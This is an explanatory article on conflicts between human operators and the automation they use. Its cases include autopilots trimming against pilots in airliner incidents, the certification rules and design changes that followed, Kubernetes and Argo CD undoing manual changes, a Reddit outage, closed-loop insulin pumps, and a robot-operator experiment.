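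At a height of about 550 feet, the autothrottle began to raise the thrust toward its go-around setting. The engines' fan speed went from 68% to 96% of its reference value in 19 seconds, and the aircraft rose above its intended path. The copilot pulled the four thrust levers back to idle and held them there.

This took only as much force as lifting a few kilograms. The copilot tried to disconnect the autothrottle but could not find the button, which was on the levers. On the cockpit recording, the copilot said "OK, disconnect" without naming what to disconnect, and the captain did not respond. The captain didn't know the levers were pushing forward.

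About two seconds before touchdown, the lever for the outer left engine slipped out of the copilot's hand and moved forward. That engine went to 107% in forward thrust, and the crew put the other three into reverse. The flight system treated a lever above idle as a sign that the crew meant to go around, so it kept the spoilers (wing panels that help an aircraft slow down) from extending and disarmed the automatic brakes. The aircraft veered off the right side of the runway and stopped with its nose in a lagoon. Four of the 272 people on board went to hospital with minor injuries.

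The autothrottle switched itself off two seconds after touchdown, as designed. But the engine stayed at high power because nobody pulled its thrust lever back, just as a stabilizer stays where the auto-trim left it.

At Tahiti, though, the copilot's hand and the motor acted on the same levers, so the engines stayed at idle while the copilot held the levers, and no opposing input built up in another control. In the autopilot cases, the pilots had to push or pull harder as the trim ran. The load at Tahiti was easy to hold, so the copilot had little warning of what would happen on release.

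### What recurs and what varies

| Event | Automation's target | Furthest opposing trim | What stopped the trim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A300, 1985 | 4,200 feet | Nose-up limit | A change of autopilot mode |
| A300, Helsinki, 1989 | Go-around climb | 8° nose-up | Autopilot went off, cause uncertain |
| A310, Moscow, 1991 | Go-around climb | 12° nose-up | Force on the column, once a mode change allowed it |
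| Saab 2000, Sumburgh, 2014 | 2,000 feet | Almost 9° nose-down | An unrelated data fault |

Pressing the disconnect button on the control wheel would have stopped the trim in any of these cases. Helsinki is the only case in which a pilot may have pressed it, and the investigators could not determine whether one did.

One reason is that every crew was wrong about whether the autopilot was on. In 1985 and 2014, the crews thought it was off while it was trimming against them, so they had no reason to press the button. At Helsinki and Moscow, the crews thought it was still on after it had gone off. A pilot who believes this can easily attribute to the autopilot a load that now comes from the stabilizer, and only retrimming can remove that load.

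Crews also looked for mechanical explanations. The AAIB report describes a Fokker 100 near Paris in November 2000 whose elevator controls jammed, probably because of ice. The pilots partly freed them, and at about the same time the autopilot came back on, though neither pilot remembered engaging it. The ice then cleared without the crew noticing, and they were soon holding the column almost fully forward against the auto-trim. The captain moved passengers to the front of the cabin to help bring the nose down, and finally tried the manual trim wheel, which disconnected the autopilot.

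Changes in control authority mattered more than the length of the struggle. Ten seconds of pushing and 2.5° of stabilizer movement were enough to create the conditions for the Helsinki upset, while the Saab's pilots kept control for more than two minutes. In the three Airbus cases, the nose rose furthest after thrust increased on an aircraft that was already out of trim. In the Saab, higher speed made the column less effective relative to the trim.

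The timing of disengagement also mattered. The AAIB concluded that a disconnect triggered by about 25 pounds of force would have switched off the Saab's autopilot some 20 seconds after the lightning strike, at about 2,200 feet, and prevented the loss of control. At Moscow, a force-triggered disconnect switched off the autopilot only after the stabilizer had reached 12°, and the worst of the upset followed.

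The pilots' intentions also varied. The pilot at Moscow wanted a gentler climb than the autopilot was flying. The captain at Helsinki had triggered the climb by accident and was trying to prevent it. The crew in 1985 wanted a different altitude. In March 1994, the captain's son turned the wheel of an A310 over Siberia while sitting in his father's seat. This overrode the autopilot in roll, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 75 people on board. The BEA grouped this crash with the events at Helsinki, Moscow, Tahiti and Nagoya. None of these intentions affected the autopilots' responses, because their control loops did not measure them.

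MCAS, the Boeing software involved in the two 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, also moved a stabilizer against the pilots, but on both flights it was responding to a false sensor reading. It operated with the autopilot off and trimmed nose-down when a sensor indicated too high an angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. When the pilots trimmed back up with their switches, MCAS stopped, but about five seconds after they released the switches it could trim down again because the false reading was still there. MCAS had no target altitude or flight path, so it was not correcting an error that the pilots' pull had created. In the autopilot cases, the measurements were accurate and the autopilot was working toward a target the crew didn't want.

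### Why incident reports cannot give a rate

These reports show that crews on several types of aircraft have fought their automation, and how each conflict developed, but not how often this happens or how often it ends badly. Investigators normally examine a conflict in detail only if it frightens the crew or damages the aircraft, so most conflicts that end harmlessly are missing.

According to indirect testimony in the Tahiti investigation, several other Air France pilots had already experienced the same unexpected go-around. They disconnected the autopilot and autothrottle and carried on. They had not understood the cause and did not report the event, so nobody identified the problem until an aircraft went into the lagoon.

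Some crews could not report a conflict accurately. The Saab's pilots remembered the autopilot disconnecting and did not remember climbing above 2,000 feet. Without the data recorder, their account would have pointed to an elevator failure caused by lightning. The AAIB also describes a Cessna business jet that landed at Edinburgh in 2008 at 193 knots because the captain found the controls too stiff to fly any slower. It stopped 50 meters before the end of the runway. The autopilot was probably still on, with its indicator light not working, but the aircraft had no data recorder to confirm this.

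Counts also depend on how the category is defined. The BEA's 1995 list contained seven events in which pilots had acted against the automation or its displayed instructions, but a definition that required an engaged autopilot would exclude two of them. One was a near-crash of an A310 at Paris Orly in September 1994, which the Japanese report attributes to a pilot who trimmed nose-up by switch while pushing on the column, with the autopilot already off. The other was a fatal A320 crash at Bangalore in 1990, in which the pilot was flying by hand while the autothrottle held the engines at idle.

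The largest count comes from the Dutch aviation authority, which knew of at least 10 events on Fokker 70 and 100 aircraft by July 2006. The count covers only reported events, so the true number may be higher. The total number of times that pilots pushed against an engaged autopilot on those aircraft is not given, so the count can't show how often doing so led to an event.

Airlines can calculate rates for some problems. Air France generated statistics on its approaches automatically, so it could calculate that 3.38% of them were not stable at 500 feet in 1992, down from 4.15% two years earlier. A comparable rate for autopilot overrides would require checking ordinary flights for force on the column while the autopilot was engaged, including all the flights on which the pilot let go after a second and nothing happened.

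## Design surveys and certification rules: making an autopilot yield

A pilot can always switch an autopilot off, but the crews in these incidents did not know they needed to. Manufacturers have therefore looked for ways to make the autopilot yield when a pilot pushes on the controls. Most of their remedies signal to the autopilot that a person is acting, while warnings alert the pilot to what the autopilot is doing.

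| Remedy | Signal | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Disengage above a set force | Force on the column or sidestick | Airbus A320, Boeing 777, modified A300 |
| Disengage when the pilot trims | A press of the trim switches | Boeing 737, modified Fokker 100 |
| Stop the auto-trim from opposing the pilot | Column input against the direction of trim | Boeing 747, 757 and 767 with one autopilot on |
| Warn the crew | Trim movement or an out-of-trim state, shown to the pilots | Embraer 120, Saab 2000 |

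### Disengaging above a set force

A sensor in the pilot's controls measures how hard the pilot is pushing or pulling, and the autopilot switches off when the force passes a threshold. The sensor gives the controller a separate measurement of the operator's push (h in the earlier algebra), which a plain feedback loop doesn't have.

The force threshold for disengaging the autopilot differs between aircraft. The A300's was 33 pounds, in the modes that had one. From 1993, the turboprop maker ATR fitted force-sensing rods that disengage the autopilot at 22 pounds, according to the AAIB's *Air Accident Report 2/2016 G-LGNO* (2016). ATR made the change because crews had flown approaches by hand without disengaging the autopilot, and the autopilot's trim had then made the controls heavier. The FAA's guidance gives 25 pounds as a suitable level on some aircraft, except during approach.

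A lower threshold ends the conflict sooner and leaves less trim. In the worked example, the operator's push starts at 3 units and grows by 0.8 units a second. A threshold of 5 units would switch the automation off after 2.5 seconds, leaving 2 units of accumulated action. A threshold of 10 would take 8.75 seconds and leave 7 units.

A threshold doesn't help when the operator's push stays below it. If the operator pushes steadily with 4 units against a threshold of 5, the loop stays closed and cancels the push, and the automation is still applying 4 extra units when the operator lets go. The FAA's guidance therefore adds that a sustained force below the threshold must not create a hazard, for example by causing the auto-trim to run against the pilot. It also notes that pilots may apply a small, slow force by accident, or deliberately to "assist" the autopilot.

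Force on the controls can also change the autopilot's mode. On older Boeing 737s, a hard enough push put the autopilot into control wheel steering, in which it follows the pilot's control movements. Boeing's service history showed that crews might not notice or understand the change, so on 737s built since January 2015, the same push disengages the autopilot.

### Disengaging when the pilot trims

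On the original Fokker 70 and 100, the trim switches on the control wheel did nothing while the autopilot was on. The Dutch aviation authority assumed that a pilot who feels a heavy control column will reach for those switches. In 2006 it ordered airlines to fit, within 36 months, a unit that disengages the autopilot, with a light and a sound, when the pilot uses the switches for more than 1.5 seconds.

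That assumption fits the crews at Paris and Sumburgh, who both tried the trim switches, but pilots under strain can also forget about trim. The AAIB describes a Boeing 737 that lost speed on approach to Bournemouth, England, in 2007 after its autothrottle disengaged unnoticed. The autopilot trimmed far nose-up to stay on the approach path. With the autopilot off and the engines at full thrust, the nose rose to 44° and the aircraft stalled. The captain held the column fully forward for 30 seconds, but neither pilot touched the trim switches until 50 seconds after the captain began pushing.

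The Bournemouth crew were not opposing the autopilot, so none of the remedies based on pilot input would have prevented the trim buildup. *LOC-I and Aircraft Trim Systems*, a position paper from IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, lists normal automatic trimming followed by a large change in thrust among the main sources of out-of-trim conditions.

The Fokker change has the clearest before-and-after record. At least 10 events were reported before the modification, and Fokker had received no further reports by April 2015. The drop is in the expected direction, although these are counts of reports rather than rates.

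Disabling the switches, as on the A300 and the Saab 2000, removes the risk of a jolt. The FAA's guidance allows a manufacturer either to inhibit the pilot's trim input in this way or to make the autopilot disengage smoothly when the pilot trims.

### Stopping the auto-trim from opposing the pilot

On the Boeing 747, 757 and 767, overpowering the elevator with one autopilot engaged does not disengage the autopilot, but the system prevents the auto-trim from moving opposite to the pilot's input. When several autopilots are engaged, as in an automatic approach, force on the column disengages them.

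In the worked example of the fight, such a cut-out would have held the automation's action at 0. The operator could have kept the flight path at −3 with a steady push of −3, and on release the flight path would have gone to 0 instead of jumping to 12. But the loop would still have its old setpoint, so the automation would then climb back toward 5.

### Warning the crew

The A300 made a sound when a pilot moved the stabilizer with the electric trim switches, but not when the autopilot moved it. The FAA notes in its account of the Nagoya crash that the trim wheels and position indicators were on the center pedestal, outside the view of a pilot looking ahead and hard to read in a dark cockpit.

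In its report on the crash, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission asked Airbus to study a warning for when the stabilizer nears an out-of-trim position or keeps moving for too long, whether or not the autopilot is on. This resembles Bainbridge's proposal to monitor the automation's own effort. Under a similar provision in the FAA's guidance, nicknamed "bark before bite", the crew should get a warning before the autopilot disengages if it is holding the aircraft in a state that would be hard to fly by hand.

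The Saab 2000 already had warnings of this kind. Letters on the flight displays showed that the aircraft was out of trim, and chimes and written cautions followed. The pitch caution was on for most of the climb after the lightning strike. The captain did not know what the letters meant and did not recall noticing the cautions or chimes.

The AAIB took this as evidence that alerts are an unreliable defense, and cited in support a simulator experiment by Dehais and colleagues. The researchers told 28 pilots to expect one of five events and showed them the warnings for four, including a landing gear failure. All the pilots then had the gear failure, and half also faced windshear, a sudden change in the wind. In the windshear group, 57% missed the audible gear warning, while everyone in the other group heard it. The groups were small, but the difference is large, and the busier windshear group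 is the relevant comparison for a crew struggling with heavy controls.

### When an autopilot yields too easily

On 29 December 1972, the crew of a Lockheed L-1011 were flying near Miami on autopilot while they checked whether the nose landing gear was down. The aircraft slowly descended into the Everglades, killing 101 people. The NTSB's *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. L-1011, N310EA, Miami, Florida, December 29, 1972* (1973) describes the accident.

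The autopilot was in control wheel steering, and the NTSB found that the crew did not know how little force it took to change the aircraft's attitude in that mode. The usual explanation is that someone nudged the column and released the altitude hold without noticing. An alert sounded as the aircraft passed 1,750 feet, but the crew did not hear it. Two people had gone down to the electronics bay to look at the gear. The NTSB concluded that the problem with the gear indication had distracted the crew from the instruments.

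The autopilot at Nagoya treated a deliberate push as a disturbance, while the one at Miami probably treated an accidental push as a command. Neither system could measure intention, and a force threshold is only a rough substitute for it. The FAA's guidance defines a "significant" force as one consistent with an intention to overpower the autopilot, and gives the counterexample of a pilot who gently bumps the column while getting into or out of the seat.

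Raising the threshold makes a bump less likely to disconnect the autopilot by accident, but it lets a real conflict run longer. A warning makes accidental disconnections less dangerous, and US rules require a distinctive light and sound whenever an autopilot disengages. However, the L-1011's autopilot apparently stayed on and lost only its altitude hold. The FAA now says in its guidance that mode changes need clear indications too, and that a display alone may not be enough when the crew is busy.

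The FAA has accepted higher thresholds for disconnecting the autopilot during some approaches, landings and go-arounds, to reduce unwanted disconnections. If the autopilot disconnected accidentally during an automatic landing in fog, the pilot would have only seconds to take over.

This may be why the A300's designers kept the autopilot engaged when pilots applied force to the controls in land and go-around modes, but their original reason is unclear. The manual's stated purpose explains why a pilot could overpower the elevator but not why the autopilot stayed on. According to the FAA, the designers also assumed that crews would not make prolonged control inputs with the autopilot engaged.

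In 1993, the year before the Nagoya crash, Airbus sent airlines a bulletin describing a modification that added a force disconnect in go-around mode, but only above 400 feet. China Airlines had put off making the change. The conflict at Nagoya occurred between roughly 1,000 and 700 feet, so the height limit would not have mattered there. Both the NTSB and the Japanese commission still asked for a disconnect that works at any altitude.

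### From directives to a general rule

A week after the Nagoya crash, Taiwan ordered China Airlines to make the modification described in the 1993 bulletin. In June 1994 the BEA recommended that France make a force disconnect mandatory in land and go-around modes. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission records that France issued its directive on 17 August and gave airlines 24 months to modify their flight control computers. The FAA's directive, which took effect on 2 November, gave US operators only 10 days to add a warning to the flight manual and 60 days to make the modification.

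These directives applied to particular Airbus models. The FAA also set up a team, with members from European authorities and universities, to study how crews interact with cockpit automation in general. According to the Federal Register (2004), the FAA began the study mainly because of Nagoya. The team's report of 18 June 1996 found, among other problems, that pilots and autopilots could together create a hazardous out-of-trim condition. It also criticized flight manuals for explaining too little about what autopilots can and cannot do.

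A general rule came almost ten years later, in the FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006). It applied to new designs and significant changes to existing ones, so it did not by itself require airlines to modify older aircraft. EASA's *NPA No 18-2006* (2006) proposed a matching rule for Europe and cited the same crash.

Under the key provision, paragraph (l) of 14 CFR 25.1329, an autopilot "may not create a potential hazard" when the crew overrides it by applying force to the flight controls (eCFR text of June 2026). Paragraph (m) extends this to the autothrottle and requires that the crew be able to move the thrust levers without excessive force.

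The rule requires a result but doesn't specify how to achieve it. The 25-pound figure appears only in a note to the FAA's advisory circular, which describes one acceptable way to comply. The circular also accepts autopilots that don't disengage in response to force, if overriding them creates no hazard, even when the pilot suddenly lets go. A manufacturer can meet that condition partly with "an appropriate alert and flightcrew procedure". After the Saab incident, British investigators objected to relying on alerts in this way.

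### The survey of 22 airliner types

The AAIB compared the Saab 2000 with other airliners by asking whether each type had three attributes:

- Force on the column moves the elevator but leaves the autopilot on.
- The autopilot can trim against the pilot.
- The main trim switches do nothing while the autopilot is on.

The AAIB found that only one of the 22 types surveyed, the Saab 2000, had all three. The A300 and the Fokker 70 and 100 once had them too, but their manufacturers redesigned the autopilots after the events described earlier.

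The Embraer 120 and the modified Fokkers had part of the problem. Their autopilots can still trim against a pilot who pushes on the column, but pressing the trim switches disengages the autopilot. The survey compared the ways a pilot can end such a conflict, but did not measure how often pilots find them in time.

The survey covered 22 types but not the BAe 146, a British regional jet. In February 2022 the UK's aviation authority ordered a modification to ensure that the jet's trim switches disengage the autopilot, so the Saab 2000 may not have been quite as unusual as the survey suggested. An earlier FAA survey of seven manufacturers found some form of protection on every aircraft it examined, but it left out the Saab and the Fokkers.

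### The 2016 recommendations and the replies

The AAIB's five recommendations led to two modifications and a long argument about guidance, according to *SAAB 2000, G-LGNO*, its record of the regulators' replies up to July 2024.

| Regulator | Request | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| EASA | Review the Saab 2000 and require changes | Required a trim-switch disconnect in 2018 |
| EASA | Review other large aircraft | Found no other EU design that needed a change; the UK ordered one for the BAe 146 |
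| FAA | Review other large aircraft | Knew of no exception besides the Saab 2000 |
| FAA | Accept only autopilots that disengage under significant force and do not trim against the pilot | Agreed to revise its guidance |
| EASA | Apply the same condition in Europe | Revised its guidance in 2021, but still allowed alerts and procedures |

In comments appended to the British report, the Swedish accident investigation authority, SHK (2016), opposed any compulsory modification of the Saab 2000, which was designed in Sweden. It stressed that regulators had properly certified the aircraft and that its systems behaved as designed. SHK attributed the incident to the crew's insufficient understanding and handling of those systems, and pointed to the many warnings they had missed. It favored training and considered modifying a whole fleet on this evidence disproportionate.

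The two authorities largely agreed about what had happened, and the AAIB also found no fault in the aircraft apart from the brief data error. But a system that behaves as designed can still be badly suited to its users, and crews of A300s and Fokkers had made similar mistakes. The AAIB also doubted that simulator training could reliably change how pilots react under such stress. The Swedish argument is stronger on cost, because the case for changing this particular type rested mainly on one incident that everyone survived.

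EASA initially took a similar view, saying in February 2017 that a force-triggered disconnect would be out of proportion, though simpler improvements might be worthwhile. Saab then redesigned the wiring so that the trim switches disengage the autopilot. EASA's *Auto Flight* (2018) made this change compulsory within 3,000 flight hours or 24 months, whichever came first, and the FAA issued a matching directive (Federal Register, 2019). The modification would probably have helped at Sumburgh, where the pilots used the switches early on, but it helps only if pilots think to trim.

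The dispute over guidance lasted longer. EASA's 2021 text says the auto-trim should not oppose the crew in a way that causes unacceptable motion, but allows a manufacturer to address the risk with an alert and a procedure. The AAIB rated this "Not Adequate", because EASA could still approve a new autopilot with the Saab's original characteristics.

The FAA argued in 2017 that a force disconnect might not be feasible on older aircraft and that other designs could be safe. But it found that it had inadvertently limited its circular's advice against opposing trim to autopilots that disengage under force. After years of delays, the FAA said in June 2024 that it had adopted the British recommendation in the circular's final revision. In July 2024 the AAIB was still waiting to see whether the published text would rule out opposing trim regardless of any alert. The FAA now lists the circular as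 *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2* (2014).

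## Field observations: software and medical systems that undo manual changes

A person can correct the software that runs a large website by editing a file or stopping a program, and can counteract an insulin pump by eating something sweet. Neither system has a control column where a sensor could measure the person's effort, so the controller often measures only the result.

### Reconciliation loops

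Kubernetes is an open-source system for running software on a cluster, a group of computers that share the work. It relies on **reconciliation loops**, programs that repeatedly compare a system's current state with the state engineers have declared, and make or request changes to remove any difference. The official documentation page *Controllers* introduces these programs, called controllers, with the example of a room thermostat. The declared state serves as the setpoint.

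Suppose the declared state is three running copies of a web server. The controller counts the copies repeatedly for as long as it runs, and if one crashes, it counts two and requests a third. Now suppose an engineer deletes a misbehaving copy by hand, wanting only two while they investigate. The controller again requests a third, because a deletion and a crash leave the same count.

The engineer can get two copies by changing the declared number. That number is the setpoint for the loop that counts copies, so the change lasts unless a team has added an outer loop that holds the declared number to a different target.

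Argo CD is one such tool. The team keeps its configuration files in Git, which records successive versions of files. According to Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy*, the tool compares those files with the live cluster and applies the Git version when they differ. By default, it syncs automatically every three minutes. With an option called self-heal, it also syncs when someone has changed the cluster directly, waiting five seconds by default before it syncs again.

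If the file in Git specifies three copies and the engineer sets the live number to two, Kubernetes removes a copy, Argo CD changes the number back to three, and Kubernetes starts another copy. The engineer changed the setpoint of the inner loop, Kubernetes, but the outer loop, Argo CD, treated that change as a disturbance. The crews who fought altitude hold could have ended the conflict by choosing a new target, because no outer loop would have changed it back.

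Teams accept systems that undo manual changes because such changes also cause problems. An engineer who fixes a fault by changing a live setting may forget to record the change. The configuration files then no longer match the running system, and the fault returns when someone rebuilds the system from them. Quickly undoing manual changes encourages people to record them and also removes mistakes.

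Argo CD's defaults limit the control loop's authority, especially over destructive actions. Self-heal is off unless a team turns it on, so a manual change can survive until a new commit (a recorded change in Git) triggers a sync. Automated sync also leaves a resource running after it is removed from the files, unless the team enables deletion. Even then, a safeguard prevents the tool from deleting everything in an application.

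Engineers normally change a setting by committing the new value to Git. They can also leave the setting undeclared. Kubernetes recommends this for certain add-ons when a separate autoscaler adjusts the number of copies, since reconciliation would otherwise keep resetting that number. Argo CD's *Skip Application Reconcile* describes an experimental feature that pauses reconciliation for one application. The application's status also stops updating during the pause, so anyone relying on it could miss how far the live system has drifted.

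While automated sync is on, Argo CD blocks attempts to roll an application back to an earlier version. This may be inconvenient in an emergency, but the engineer finds out immediately. The A300, by contrast, accepted a push on the column and then gradually trimmed against it.

It is sometimes less clear why a manual change fails. Kubernetes has a component that restores certain add-ons if anyone edits or deletes them, and Kubernetes' *Addon-manager* advises against direct edits for this reason. In a forum post, *Editing Istio as a GKE add-on*, an engineer using Google's hosted version of Kubernetes describes changing the type of a network service, but it reverted every time. The engineer had identified the probable cause and tried changing, then removing, the label that selects this behavior, but neither worked. The component may have been restoring the label too, but this isn't clear from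 the post.

Unlike the airline crews, this engineer apparently understood what the automation was doing and still couldn't find a way to stop it. This is only one complaint, though, and the official documentation describes what these loops do but doesn't report how often they remove a change that somebody needed.

### The Reddit outage of 11 August 2016

At Reddit, engineers switched off a controller before starting work, and a reconciliation loop switched it back on. Williams, who led the company's infrastructure team, describes the incident in a 2017 conference talk, *The Evolution of Reddit.com's Architecture*.

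Reddit's traffic at night is about half its daytime level, so the company used an autoscaler, a program that starts and stops rented servers as demand changes. Each server registered itself in a shared directory called ZooKeeper. The autoscaler treated any server missing from the directory as failed and replaced it.

The engineers needed to move this directory to a different network. They planned to start a new directory, stop the autoscaler, point all the servers and then the autoscaler to the new directory, and restart the autoscaler.

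Operators had repointed about a third of the servers to a new directory when those servers shut down. Puppet, a tool that keeps machines in line with a declared configuration, ran every half hour on the autoscaler's machine, and it had detected that the autoscaler was stopped and restarted it. The autoscaler was still reading the old directory, which no longer listed the repointed servers, so it terminated them.

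Puppet correctly detected that the autoscaler was off and reversed a deliberate change, much as the autopilots had. The autoscaler then acted on a wrong measurement, like the false sensor reading in the MCAS crashes. The engineers had disengaged the automation first, a precaution the airline crews missed, but Puppet restarted the autoscaler because a running autoscaler was part of the state it maintained.

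Restarting the servers did not immediately restore the site. Some of the lost machines were caches, which hold frequently used data in memory so that the databases don't have to supply it each time. Their replacements started empty, and the databases couldn't handle the extra requests. Stopping the controller doesn't refill an empty cache, just as it doesn't correct an out-of-trim stabilizer. BYU's *Why Reddit was down on Aug 11*, an entry in a database of software incidents, reports that the site was down for an hour and a half and then slow for another hour and a half.

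Secondary accounts disagree on the details. BYU quotes Reddit's announcement as saying that the autoscaler terminated many application and caching servers "in 16 seconds", but wrongly dates the outage to 2017. The Register reported it in August 2016, and Williams also places it in the middle of that year. The Register's report mistakenly describes staff switching off ZooKeeper instead of the autoscaler. O'Reilly's *Governor*, an extract from a book on software design, says the autoscaler decided to shut down nearly every machine. Williams's figure of a third is more credible, partly because it matches the share of servers that had already moved.

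BYU's summary and Williams also differ slightly on why Puppet reverted the change. According to the summary, Puppet detected that somebody had made the change manually. Williams mentions only the half-hourly run. A difference from the declared configuration would have been enough by itself to trigger the reversal.

Williams concluded that a program able to terminate servers should first check whether it is about to terminate a large share of them, and stop if so. Reddit was building this limit into its next autoscaler. Williams also suggested that an exit command at the top of the autoscaler's script would have made the restart harmless. That would have worked only if Puppet wasn't also maintaining the script, since Puppet could otherwise have removed the command. Changing the configuration that Puppet enforced, or pausing Puppet on that machine, would have been a more direct remedy.

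Like the aviation reports, this case can't show how often such reversals cause damage, because harmless ones attract little attention.

### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it as a drug. Too little leaves glucose high, and too much causes hypoglycemia, or a "low", which can lead to confusion and unconsciousness.

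Automated insulin delivery systems combine a glucose sensor, a pump and an algorithm that adjusts delivery every 5 to 10 minutes to keep glucose near a target. *Closed-loop therapy*, a review of these systems, notes that some algorithms use proportional and integral terms, while others calculate doses from predicted glucose. Doctors call the systems hybrid because users must still enter meals and usually also request insulin to cover them. The 2026 standards of the American Diabetes Association removed certain treatment requirements for starting automated delivery, so more people may use it with less experience managing insulin themselves.

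Exercise often lowers glucose, so people using a hybrid closed-loop insulin system may eat extra carbohydrate beforehand to raise their glucose first. The system counters this deliberate rise with more insulin, which can cause low glucose during the exercise. Boughton, Hartnell and colleagues (2020), in *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy*, advise against loading up on carbohydrate in advance. Users can instead raise the system's glucose target, ideally from 90 minutes before the exercise, and eat small amounts as needed.

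A manual dose for high glucose causes a different problem, because the user and the controller both act to lower it. The controller has already increased insulin delivery, but insulin under the skin takes time to work, so glucose stays high and the user may assume that the system isn't doing enough. If the user adds a dose, both amounts eventually take effect, and Boughton and colleagues warn that low glucose is the likely result.

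The controller can cut its own delivery as glucose falls, but it can't remove insulin already in the body. If a user needs 2 extra units and takes 2 after the loop has already delivered 1.5 of them, the excess is 1.5 units. A pump that normally delivers 0.75 units an hour would have to stop completely for two hours to offset that. Unlike the autopilots, which could overpower the pilots' corrections, the pump may have too little authority to protect the user from an excessive one.

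It can also be hard for users to take the loop's action into account. Boughton and colleagues point out that a pump's dose calculator may include insulin from the user's earlier doses but not what the loop has delivered. They therefore recommend checking the loop's recent delivery before taking a manual correction. Their advice differs from ordinary treatment in several situations:

| Situation | Common response without a loop | Advice with a loop |
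|---|---|---|
| High glucose | Take a correction dose | First check how much insulin the loop has delivered |
| Late dose for a meal | Take the full dose | Reduce or skip it |
| Mild low | Eat 15–20 g of carbohydrate | Sometimes 4 g is enough |
| High glucose with ketones, a sign of too little insulin | Take larger corrections | Switch to manual mode, then take larger corrections |

Only the advice on ketones tells users to disengage the loop. If the cause seems to be a fault in the tube that carries insulin into the body, they should also inject the correction dose with a pen, because the pump may record insulin that never reached them.

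Users sometimes have good reason to intervene, because illness or a high-fat meal can require more insulin than the algorithm's safety limits allow. *Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm* describes how users then have to add manual doses and risk taking too much.

### Sugar for a low

An automated insulin pump has often already stopped delivering insulin by the time its user eats sugar to treat low glucose. Pinsker, Bartee and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Necessitates Less Carbohydrate Supplementation to Rescue Hypoglycemia*, studied 10 adults for 20 hours in a research center. The participants' pumps stopped delivering insulin 59 times because an algorithm predicted low glucose. In 52 of those cases, the participants received no sugar and their glucose did not become low.

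Staff gave carbohydrate in the other seven cases, five of which involved low blood glucose. The median amount was 9 grams, compared with the 15 to 20 grams that standard guidelines recommend, and nobody needed a second treatment. The researchers calculated that the insulin the pump withheld was equivalent to another 14 grams of carbohydrate on average, so the pump contributed more to the recovery than the food did.

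Glucose rose by an average of 55 mg/dL in these seven cases. After the two largest treatments, of 16 grams each, it rose by 75 and 105 mg/dL but stayed within the normal target range. The study was small, and staff chose the amounts case by case. Its pumps could pause insulin but could not add more in response to the sugar, so the study could not show whether a pump that adds insulin would counteract the treatment.

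A larger trial, *Hypoglycaemia incidence and recovery during home use of hybrid closed‐loop insulin delivery*, compared 60 adults during periods with and without a closed loop. They had 377 lows with the loop and 662 without it. But two hours after a low, their glucose was higher with the loop. Eating too much sugar to treat the low could explain this, but the insulin the loop had withheld could also have contributed.

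Many people already eat more than the guidelines recommend when their blood sugar is low. In *How do hypoglycaemias affect the everyday life of people with diabetes*, a survey that wasn't limited to users of automated delivery, 43% of respondents with type 1 diabetes took more than 25 grams to treat a low. For children on a closed loop, the Italian guidance *Recommendations for recognizing, risk stratifying, treating, and managing children and adolescents* now recommends 0.1 grams of glucose per kilogram of body weight instead of 0.3, so a 30-kilogram child would take 3 grams instead of 9.

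Trials like these have a known number of participants and hours, unlike the aviation reports, so researchers can measure how often low blood sugar occurs. But the published counts don't show how many lows began with a manual dose, or how often taking sugar led a pump to deliver more insulin. Total lows fell with automated delivery in that trial, so any harm from these conflicts was smaller than the benefit of automation.

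### Telling the controller about a correction

*The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, a position statement from Italian medical societies, describes how eating sugar to treat low glucose can lead to a second low when the SmartGuard algorithm is controlling insulin. The sugar raises glucose quickly, the algorithm may respond with an automatic correction dose, and glucose can then fall too far again. Users cannot tell SmartGuard that they ate the sugar as a treatment.

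CamAPS FX, an app developed from research in Cambridge, lets users mark carbohydrate as a treatment for low blood glucose, and the algorithm then gives no insulin to cover it. Unlike a force sensor on a pilot's column, this entry records why the user acted as well as what they did. But the user has to remember to make the entry while dealing with the low.

Users can also adjust the algorithm itself. In SmartGuard, a temporary target of 150 mg/dL stops automatic correction doses while it is active. *Impact of Ultra-Rapid Insulin on Boost and Ease-Off* describes two settings in the Cambridge app for unusual conditions. Boost makes the algorithm assume that the user needs about 35% more insulin, while Ease-off raises the glucose target and reduces delivery. In both cases, the algorithm still responds to glucose readings, but it accounts for the user's change instead of counteracting it.

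When these options are too limited, some users get more insulin by entering "fake carbohydrates", meaning food they don't intend to eat. The Italian position statement suggests this for some pregnant SmartGuard users, who can overstate a meal's carbohydrates by 10% to 70%. This gets around a safety feature that would otherwise reduce the dose. For CamAPS FX, the statement advises against relying on fake entries after meals and recommends a manual dose instead. It bases most of these strategies on expert consensus and clinical experience, with little evidence from randomized trials.

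## Experiments with people and robots

Unlike crash investigators, researchers in a laboratory can rerun an event with a different crew or autopilot, and with much less at stake. They have staged conflicts between people and automation, tracked where the people were looking, and tested robot arms that learn from a push instead of resisting it.

### Thirteen operators and a robot with a low battery

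In *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions*, Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2012) arranged for a robot to start driving home while its operator was busy with something else. The 13 participants, French defense staff who had operated robots before, each sat in a closed room and watched the view from a ground robot outdoors. In supervised mode, the robot followed a route by itself. Participants could override it by moving a joystick, but only until they let go.

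The mission took about four minutes. Participants had to find a metal target and read a short message on each side of it, which meant steering the robot to within 1.5 meters. While they were doing this, the experimenter triggered a low-battery event, and the robot began returning to base by the shortest route. The screen showed an orange battery icon with a message, a flashing mode label, and a new mission stage called "Back to Base". All the participants had practiced this failure once during training and had been told to let the robot return.

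Nine of the 13 participants kept steering the robot back to the target. Each time they released the joystick, it rolled away and they took over again. Afterwards, all nine said that the robot's behavior had surprised them and that they had noticed none of the changes on the screen. Eye-tracking data support their account, since none of them looked at the battery icon during the conflict, although they had about 50 seconds to find the problem. The other four looked at the icon and soon let the robot leave.

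The automation was right in this case, unlike at Helsinki, where the captain had triggered the go-around by accident. The joystick also had full authority while the participant held it, so no opposing trim built up and the controls didn't get heavier. A setpoint change they didn't notice was still enough to get most people stuck.

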